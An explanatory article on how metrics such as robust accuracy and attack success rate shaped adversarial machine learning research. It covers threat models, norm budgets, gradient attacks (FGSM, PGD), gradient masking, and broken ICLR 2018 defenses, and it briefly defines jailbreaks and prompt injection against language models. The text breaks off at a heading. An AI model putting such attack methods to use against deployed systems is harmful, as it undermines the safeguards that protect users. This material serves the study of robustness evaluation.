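# How Headline Metrics Shaped Research on Attacking and Defending AI Models

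## What do researchers count when they attack or defend an AI model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how AI models behave when someone tries to make them fail. Researchers build attacks and defenses and report how often each one works. Early work dealt with spam filters and image classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. Much of the field now studies large language models, which take text and write text in reply.

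Papers in the field rely on a headline metric, the one number readers use to compare and rank them. For image classifiers, it is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has made the allowed changes. For language models, it is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that count as achieved. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing a model by attacking it) in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found an attack success rate in 66 of them. Both metrics depend on earlier decisions about what the attacker may do and what goes into the count.

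### Adversarial examples and threat models

The last step in a classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the model's answer. An adversarial example is an input designed to make that answer wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, under which the input needs no special property except that an adversary supplied it. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for a correctly classified image with a change so slight that a person would see the same picture. This narrower use goes back to experiments on image classifiers in 2013.

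Any claim to resist such inputs needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe each part in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The attacker may want any mistake (an untargeted attack) or one particular mistake (a targeted attack). A malware author, for instance, gains when a detector labels a malicious program harmless, but not when it labels a harmless program malicious. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The threat model must also limit how the attacker can change the input, since anyone can stop a classifier from answering "cat" by replacing the photograph with one of a dog.

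Carlini and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why researchers test with an attacker instead of random noise. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure has a much better chance of telling the two apart.

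### How large is a change?

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker by the size of the change, and they measure size with an Lp norm, one of a family of formulas. If $v_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value, then

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$, this is L2, the ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ grows, the largest single change dominates the sum, and the limit, L∞, is the largest change to any one pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

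Suppose two attackers each alter a copy of the same grey four-pixel picture, in which brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first brightens all four pixels by 8/255, about 0.031. This change has an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of √(4 × 0.031²), about 0.063. The second brightens only one pixel, by 16/255. The L2 size is again 0.063, but the L∞ size doubles to 0.063. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows the first change but not the second, even though their L2 sizes are equal.

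The two norms differ much more on real pictures. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of robust models. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, it used budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. Changing every number by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget. Conversely, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single colour value by half its full range, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget permits.

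No distance metric perfectly measures what looks similar to people. Carlini and Wagner (2016) conceded this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and left the search for a good metric to future work. They used L2, L∞ and L0 (which counts the altered pixels) largely because most earlier papers had used one of the three.

### From accuracy to success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter, because an image counts only if the model gets it right under every change within the budget. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$,

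$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

Researchers can't try every δ, and computing exact robust accuracy is intractable for networks of any useful size. Instead, they run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may have been too weak to find a δ that would have worked. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the paper by Croce and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of at most 66.56%.

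Robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget ε grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluators should report the whole decline instead of following the standard practice of reporting accuracy at a single budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made much the same case. Evaluators could also drop the fixed budget and report the average size of the smallest change that fools the model, a definition that Carlini and colleagues list alongside the usual one.

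Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, but only 55 after an attacker alters them. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. The attack's success rate depends on which images are counted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) count only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The attack caused errors on 40 of those 95, a success rate of 42%. But one can also count every image that the model gets wrong under attack, including the 5 it got wrong beforehand. That gives 45 out of 100, or 45%, which is one minus robust accuracy. The two rates are equal when clean accuracy is 100%, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes.

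Three percentage points may sound harmless, but the choice can reverse a ranking. Compare the model above with an invented rival:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success, over images first classified correctly | Attack success, over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 40/95 = 42% | 45/100 = 45% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 30/80 = 37.5% | 50/100 = 50% |

B looks more robust by the first success rate because it loses a smaller share of the answers it had right, while A looks more robust by the second because it gives more right answers under attack. Both calculations are sound. *RobustBlack* leaves out the initial errors to isolate the attack's effect, but someone who relies on the model's answers will care about the total number of errors.

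Language models have no single correct label for each input and no natural ε. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. In either case somebody needs a judge: the rule, person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. *HarmBench* (2024), a test suite for jailbreaks, defines the attack success rate for a forbidden behaviour $y$ as

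$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's response, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Other papers count goals in place of prompts. They may count success from a single response to each goal (one-shot), or count a goal as achieved if any of K responses succeeds (best-of-K).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack's measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the range of goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Changing how success is judged can therefore change the rate greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96.0% success rate for one family of attacks when they searched the replies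 for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when they used a model to rate how specific and convincing the replies were.

### How a metric can steer research

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks (shared tests with fixed data and a fixed score) organize research as well as evaluate it. They could organize research in adversarial machine learning in three ways.

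A metric can determine which problems researchers treat as legitimate. The pixel test offers a clear goal, a bounded attacker and an automatic score, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that work on language models has lost all three. Newcomers can start on the pixel problem at once because they have a score to beat, whereas researchers who study tilted photographs have no agreed limit on the attacker's changes and so no shared table of results to enter. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist quoted by Lotfi and colleagues, compares machine learning practice to a search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals where small steps raise a score. *Machine Learning that Matters* had already argued in 2012 that a popular archive of shared datasets had drawn too much effort into predicting labels and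 quantities, at the expense of other problems.

Reviewers use the numbers too, so metrics can affect which results look publishable. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this reliance on metrics to the late 1980s, when US government funders pushed AI research toward measurable progress on set tasks. Scores showed quickly and clearly who was ahead, but they also encouraged caution. When only top accuracy earns high-status publication, the two sociologists write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods" (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Robustness papers show signs of the same attitude. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), for example, calls a top rank on RobustBench "compelling evidence" that a method works. A new approach also has to compete with rivals whose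 settings other people have tuned for years. However, Lotfi and colleagues recall that the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a way of producing artificial images, made no claim to beat existing methods and received a sceptical review, yet the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in the field.

The most direct route runs through training, where the metric becomes the thing that methods optimize. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness as the average, over the data, of the worst loss within the budget:

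$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the chosen distance and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. Adversarial training turns this expression into a procedure. For each training image, an attack searches for the allowed change that raises $L$ most. The training step then adjusts the model to lower $L$ on the altered image, and the cycle repeats. The model is thus trained with the same norm and budget that the test uses. Rando and colleagues point out that something similar can happen with jailbreaks. A defense whose output filter resembles the judge may score almost perfectly and still let through harmful answers that the judge would miss. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a slower version across machine learning, in which researchers adopt accepted benchmarks without questioning their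 assumptions and then design algorithms around the scores.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975. Central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets because those measures moved with inflation, but the relationship usually broke down once they did. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts this history and gives the popular wording, which Marilyn Strathern published in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score is informative as long as the easiest way to raise it is to do the thing it stands for, but people who gain from a high score will look for easier ways. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists some of these for AI benchmarks, including training on data that contains the test items and reporting results selectively.

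El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed. Roughly, if very large discrepancies are rare, the top scorers are still mostly good at the real task, but if they are common enough, the very top scores go to cases where the discrepancy is huge. Gilmer and colleagues consider adversarial examples an instance of the law, since an attacker optimizes an input against the model until the model's output no longer matches what is in the picture.

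A metric can narrow a field even if nobody games it. Ràfols and Stirling, who write on research evaluation, distinguish "goal displacement", where the indicator becomes a goal in itself, from "task reduction", where people drop activities the indicator does not count. Robust accuracy could remain a valid measure of resistance to small pixel changes while researchers studied no other kind of attack.

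### Telling steering from reflection

None of these mechanisms shows that metrics steered the field. Researchers may have already cared about small pixel changes and picked a metric to suit. Plausibility alone can't settle the question, as an example from research policy illustrates. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003) came to the plausible conclusion that paying universities by the number of papers had raised Australian output while the papers' impact declined. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and found the earlier paper's main conclusions incorrect.

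Timing could help show whether a metric steered research or reflected existing interests. If it steered research, the shift in topics should follow its adoption rather than already be under way. Simply comparing paper counts before and after adoption would mislead, because the whole field was growing. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) addresses this with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group. Suppose papers on a topic rise from 100 to 300 a year after a leaderboard opens, while papers on a similar topic without one rise from 100 to 250. The method would attribute 50 extra papers a year to the leaderboard rather than 200, and this estimate holds only if the two topics would otherwise have grown by the same amount.

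*Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2020) made this kind of comparison across more than 11,000 topics. In the five to ten years after a prize, prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than matched topics and drew 37% more new entrants, and funding did not account for the growth. Recognition may well draw researchers to a topic, but prize committees may also be good at spotting topics that are about to grow.

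The distribution of gains across settings offers separate evidence of whether researchers were optimizing for the benchmark. If defenses improved a great deal at an L∞ budget of 8/255 but hardly at all at a slightly larger budget, in L2, or against rotated images, that would suggest they were. A broad interest in robustness should produce gains across more settings. Some spillover is likely either way, so the useful measure is how steeply the gains shrink as conditions differ more from the benchmark.

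The last kind of evidence comes from replacing a measure. If researchers had been following the metric rather than the underlying problem, their effort should shift when the metric changes, even though the problem has stayed the same. But new measures are rarely introduced without an accompanying argument. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) found that papers that had changed research agendas tended to pair their claims with something usable, such as a measurement protocol or a proposed benchmark. The sample was small and hand-picked, but if the pattern is general, a shift that follows a new metric may be due as much to the argument that came with it as to the metric itself.

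## How did small pixel changes become the standard test?

Research on fooling classifiers began with attackers who had something to gain. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past filters by editing the e-mails, as Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) recount in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*. The filters were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total is too high. A spammer can therefore get through by removing suspicious words or adding innocent ones. But the edited message still has to sell something, so any edit that makes it less persuasive costs the spammer money. A malware author has a similar problem, because the disguised program must still run.

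Barreno and colleagues later sorted attacks and defenses into a taxonomy that defined threat models. None of these researchers looked for the smallest possible change, since a spammer has no reason to keep an e-mail close to an earlier draft.

Serban and colleagues also write that earlier papers mostly dealt with security systems, such as spam and virus detectors, while after 2013 researchers asked whether any use of machine learning is secure. Many of these later researchers seemed unaware of the older work and its emphasis on threat models. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) admits that he had read none of those early results before he and David Wagner wrote what became one of the most cited papers in computer security.

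### A puzzle about neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were studying how neural networks behave, not how criminals might attack them, when they reported two "counter-intuitive properties" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. One was that a barely visible change to an image could alter a network's answer. For an image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change, measured in L2, that made the network give that label. They succeeded with every image they tried, including a set of photographs that the network labelled as ostriches after they were altered.

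This was puzzling because researchers expected a good classifier to behave smoothly near the images it had learned from. Tests with random noise seemed to confirm this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 grey pixels, a network still classified 51% of the images correctly when noise made the digits hardly readable. Its accuracy fell to zero under designed changes about one-sixteenth as large. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely different pictures. Across pairs of MNIST models, the share of altered images that also fooled the second model ranged from 2% to 87%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the networks had "intrinsic blind spots".

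Failures caused by small pixel changes drew attention partly because models had become more accurate. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recalls that most researchers had found such failures uninteresting while models made mistakes all the time. Around 2013, models reached human-level scores on several benchmarks, and a mistake on a nearly unchanged photograph became surprising. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published a similar gradient-based attack earlier that year. Researchers were interested in small pixel changes before there was a standard score for resisting them, so the metric can't have created that interest.

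### From the smallest change to a fixed budget

Szegedy and colleagues measured how much an image had to change before the network made a mistake. To measure robust accuracy, researchers instead fix how much the image can change and count the mistakes. Researchers introduced this approach a year later, along with a much faster attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the mistakes on networks behaving too much like linear models. A linear model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the total rises by about 3.1. Random changes of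 the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.06.

In a neural network, the gradient plays the part of the weights. It shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

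If the loss were linear, no other change within the L∞ limit would raise it more. The attack was also fast enough to run throughout training, unlike the 2013 search. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training cut one MNIST network's error rate under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The fast gradient attack has held up better than the linear explanation behind it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were significantly more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation predicts.

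Carlini and Wagner then made the choice of norm a setting in one general method. Their attack looks for a change δ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_p + c\,g(x+\delta),$$

where $g$ falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants, and $c$ sets how much success counts against size. They built versions for L0, L2 and L∞. Szegedy and colleagues had used L2, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for L∞, and Papernot and colleagues had argued for L0. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the new attack could fool a leading network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. Carlini and Wagner offered their attacks as a benchmark for future defenses.

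### The min-max objective

Attacks and defenses still lacked a common formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supplied one, borrowing a form with a long history in statistics and optimization:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The expression to the right of $\min_\theta$ is the usual measure of robustness, the average over the data of the worst loss an attacker can cause. Here δ is the attacker's change, and the set $S$ contains every allowed change, which in the main experiments meant all those within an L∞ budget. The images $x$ and their labels $y$ come from the data distribution $P$, and θ are the network's weights. The outer minimum represents the defender's goal of finding the weights that make this average as low as possible.

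Any attack, including the one-step fast gradient sign method, is an attempt to find the inner maximum, and adversarial training is an attempt to find the outer minimum. If the loss is small for every change in $S$, no attack limited to those changes can succeed, which gives defenders a precise goal. But this guarantee covers only changes in $S$. Mądry and colleagues wanted $S$ to capture which images look alike to people, and they left better definitions of it to future work.

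One step was not enough to find the inner maximum. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks. At a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, it got 74.5% of images right against a one-step attack but only 3.0% against an attack that took many small steps. Mądry and colleagues trained on a many-step attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, brings any value that has gone too far back to the limit, and repeats:

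$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the operation that brings values back within the budget. For CIFAR-10, training used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. A pixel value of 100 therefore stayed between 92 and 108, even if all seven steps pushed it in the same direction.

Mądry and colleagues had no proof that PGD found the maximum loss, so they restarted it 100,000 times on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered closely together. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their MNIST network's accuracy fell from 98.8% on unaltered images to 89.3% against their strongest attacks, and their CIFAR-10 network's fell from 87.3% to 45.8%. They invited other researchers to attack both networks in a public challenge.

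### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

The usual MNIST budget has a partial justification. Goodfellow and colleagues first defended L∞ by pointing to the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel value discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. That argument did not cover their MNIST experiments, which used a budget of 0.25, about 64 times larger. For these, they argued in a footnote that MNIST pixels mostly mean "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

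A budget of 0.25 in each direction fits that range exactly, whereas 0.3 slightly exceeds it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) nevertheless featured results at 0.3, describing the changes as "not affecting human recognition". It advised against going above 0.4, where attacks gained little and people might notice the change. Mądry and colleagues adopted 0.3 the following year without giving a reason. They did identify an upper limit of 0.5 per pixel, above which an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

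Even at 0.3, MNIST is an odd dataset for measuring robustness. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. A white pixel darkened by 0.3 rounds back to white. No such trick works on ordinary photographs, so success on MNIST may be weak evidence of robustness on them.

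The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 has less justification. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.1 on rescaled images and gave no reason. Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues tested ImageNet models at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, so 8 was already one of several values in use when Mądry and colleagues chose it for CIFAR-10. They didn't explain their choice either, but later papers kept it. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 for most of its datasets, "similar to all previous works". It also says that changes should be imperceptible and should not alter the true label, and it lowers the budget to 3/255 for one set of greyscale medical images.

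Those two requirements can lead to different budgets. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judged, from sample CIFAR-10 pictures, that changes become visible above 16/255 and that people can no longer recognize the class above 30/255. By those estimates, researchers could double the usual budget of 8/255 if changes must stay invisible, and more than triple it if changes only have to preserve the label. Goodfellow's 2018 overview calls it a misconception that changes have to be imperceptible and recommends the largest ε that still preserves the class. The usual budget satisfies both requirements, but neither explains why researchers settled on 8/255.

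Kurakin and colleagues had also found a drawback to fixing a single budget. Networks trained at one ε became robust only to that value, so the team recommended drawing a new ε at random for each training image. Mądry and colleagues did not see this problem at budgets below the one they trained on, but their MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply at budgets just above 0.3.

### Why the test spread

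If a test uses arbitrary inputs, someone has to decide the right answer for each one. In the pixel test, researchers avoid this by assuming that an altered picture keeps its original label, which Goodfellow and colleagues called copying labels "from nearby points". Goodfellow later said the practical reason was that human labelling is slow and expensive.

A competition run by Google Brain at the 2017 NIPS conference shows how much labor this saved. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports 107 defense entries and 156 attack entries in the final round. The published scores imply that each defense was tested on 725,000 altered images, 5,000 from each of 145 working attacks. A person who spent five seconds on each image would need about 1,000 hours to check the labels. Instead, the organizers' software limited every change to the permitted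 L∞ size and counted the correct answers.

Copying an image's label to its altered version works only if the distance limit keeps different classes apart, and Goodfellow uses MNIST to show why L2 can fail. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a handwritten 4 looking like a 4, but moves it an L2 distance of 4.8. MNIST also contains a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart. An L2 budget that allows the noise would therefore let an attacker turn that 4 into the 9, making the copied label wrong. In L∞, the noise measures 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

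The norms also suit gradient methods. Staying within an L∞ budget only requires limiting how much each pixel changes, which takes almost no computation. An attacker rewriting spam has no equally simple way to make a small change or to scale back one that is too large.

The third attraction was that results could be compared. Carlini recalls that several earlier papers never properly defined a "close" image. Shared software also helped. In *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) warned that results from different implementations are not comparable, since a high score may mean either a robust model or a badly programmed attack. They provided standard versions of the attacks and a sample sentence for reporting results, which uses an ε of 0.3. Such a convention is useful even to people who doubt it. Tramèr and colleagues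 adopted the L∞ budget as the "standard model" but added that L∞ robustness is "of course not an end-goal for secure ML".

Researchers took longer to settle on how to score defenses. The 2017 competition capped pixel changes at 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, chosen at random, and ranked defenses by their average accuracy over all attacks. The winner averaged 95.3% but scored only 11.8% against its worst attack. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. The min-max objective would have favoured that defense because it measures how a model performs under the most damaging change allowed.

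### Second thoughts

In a 2022 reflection, Carlini says the paper with Wagner had "a fairly big impact" in making norm-limited attacks the standard kind. The paper offered a single attack that worked with all the common distances, which helped establish those distances as the ones to use. Carlini regrets not saying that other distances matter too, and adds that researchers still hadn't found good alternatives five years later. But Carlini attributes most of the paper's success to luck and timing, and thinks someone else would have done the work just as well. That seems plausible, since all three distances were already in use.

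Carlini still defends small changes as a test for attackers. Real attackers can often make large changes or create a new input, so anyone who succeeds when limited to small changes could also succeed without that limit. The argument doesn't apply to defenses, because a model that resists every small change may still fail against a larger one.

Goodfellow had gone further in 2018, calling norm balls (the sets of images within a given distance of an original) a "toy game". He also called them "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that biologists breed because it is easy to study. He thought the game was good for basic research because it was clear and very hard for defenders to win, but "not relevant for most practical purposes". A practical benchmark for more realistic attacks, he thought, would be one of the most valuable contributions anyone could make.

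Goodfellow had hoped that some simple idea would do well in the game, both on images the test could score and on those it couldn't. Instead, the best results came from optimizing the performance measure directly, and the resulting defenses did not generalize outside the norm ball. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had survived months of public attacks within its L∞ budget, which limits the largest change to any pixel, but other researchers broke it by switching to L1, which limits the total of all the pixel changes.

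## Why did so many reported defenses fail when others tested them?

Unlike the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, most defenses of the period did not hold up even within their own budgets. When outsiders tested them under the budgets and model access that the original papers allowed, accuracies of 50% or 80% often fell close to zero.

### A weak attack gives a high score

Ordinary test accuracy is hard to get badly wrong. Researchers run the model on images it hasn't seen and count the right answers. To measure robust accuracy, they first alter those images with an attack they choose themselves. Carlini's talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows how small the difference looks in code, where the test images `x_test` become `A(x_test, model)` and `A` is the attack.

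Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the resulting error a name. Let $L(\theta)$ be a model's average loss under the worst allowed change to each image, and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ its average loss under the changes that a particular attack $f$ finds. The model's obscurity to that attack is

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

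Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss changes that would fool the model. Suppose that 70 of 100 test images have an allowed change that fools the model, but the attack finds such a change for only 20 of them. The paper will then report 80% robust accuracy, when the true figure is 30%.

Researchers can raise a model's robustness score by making the model more robust or by making its mistakes harder to find, and they may do the second without noticing. Defenders also have to show that no attack can succeed, while a single successful attack refutes a defense, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

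### How a defense can hide its gradients

Most strong attacks on image classifiers, including PGD, follow the gradient. Some defenses make the gradient useless, an effect called gradient masking. The model still makes mistakes within the budget, but these attacks can no longer find them.

Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, is a good example. Its designers thought networks were too linear, so they tried to break up the linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.68 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds 0.6 but not 0.7. Raising the brightness to 0.681 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to step in. But raising it by the full L∞ budget of 0.031 takes it to 0.711 and flips the seventh digit. Enough flipped digits can change the network's answer, even though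 the gradient was zero.

The designers knew that ordinary gradient attacks wouldn't work on the encoded images, so they built their own. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 50%, or to 80% when the network was also adversarially trained. But images altered to fool a different network, without using the defended network's internals, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 67%. This was suspicious because an attacker with full access to the network had done less damage than one with almost no access.

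Athalye and colleagues approximated a usable gradient by running each image through the real defense but computing the gradient as though every sudden step were a gradual ramp. The approximation is slightly wrong each time but good enough over many repetitions. The encoded network's accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. That 30% is lower than the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses adversarial training without the encoding. The encoded network's designers had trained it against their own weak attack, so its training hadn't included a stronger one.

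Randomness can hide a gradient too. One defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers thought an attack that covered many more draws would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. In very long computations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or explode as the attacker traces it back to the pixels. This was the case with PixelDefend, which used a generative model to make each image more typical before classifying it. Its reported accuracy of 46% fell to 9% when the attackers again substituted an approximate gradient.

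Uesato and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions with an attack that doesn't need the model's own gradient. It nudges all the pixels in random directions and their opposites, compares the losses, and averages the results to estimate which way to change the image. The accuracy of one ImageNet defense that tried to filter out the attacker's changes fell from 75% to 0% at a budget of 2/255. Two teams found the same weakness with different methods, so the failures probably weren't specific to one attack.

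### The defenses of ICLR 2018

Nine defense papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. They reported breaking six of the seven completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly, since it kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. One of the seven was a method whose designers said they hadn't intended it as a defense, though they had argued that it could reliably detect adversarial examples.

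The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training. One was the network from Mądry and colleagues. The designers of the other had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy, at about half the usual budget. That figure was more informative than a claim of 80% that failed under later testing, but it looks worse in a table of results.

Most of the papers spent about half their space on evaluation, and Carlini describes a "serious effort to evaluate" in them, so carelessness doesn't explain the failures. He also compares the field's standards with those of cryptography, crediting the comparison to David Evans. Cryptographers call a system broken if an attack's chance of success rises from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷. In machine learning, attacks succeed about half the time against even a good defense, and every time against a broken one.

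### Changing the test behind the number

Researchers responded by keeping robust accuracy as a metric but asking for more testing before anyone reported it. They mainly asked for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defense being tested. As Athalye and colleagues define it, the attacker starts once the defense is final and uses full knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defense, the attacker has to start again.

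They also recommended combining attacks image by image. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Evaluators should report

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a} f(a(x)) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)).$$

Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 40 of 100 images, with no overlap. Either attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, which is what the formula on the right gives. The formula on the left gives 20%, because an attacker who can run both attacks will fool the model on 80 images.

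Athalye and colleagues gave readers a way to spot bad evaluations from the numbers alone. A stronger attacker can do anything a weaker one can, so it should never do worse. Their paper lists five signs that suggest an attack got stuck: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds mistakes that a gradient attack missed, allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit on changes still fails on some images.

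In 2019 Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into a long checklist. Evaluators should, for example, double the number of attack steps to see whether success still rises, and try at least one attack that uses no gradient. They should also publish their code and trained models. The ICLR study had made the need for code clear, since the attackers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them. But the checklist comes with a warning against following it blindly, because a useless defense could probably satisfy every item, and the network from Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest known, failed at least one item.

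### Thirteen more defenses

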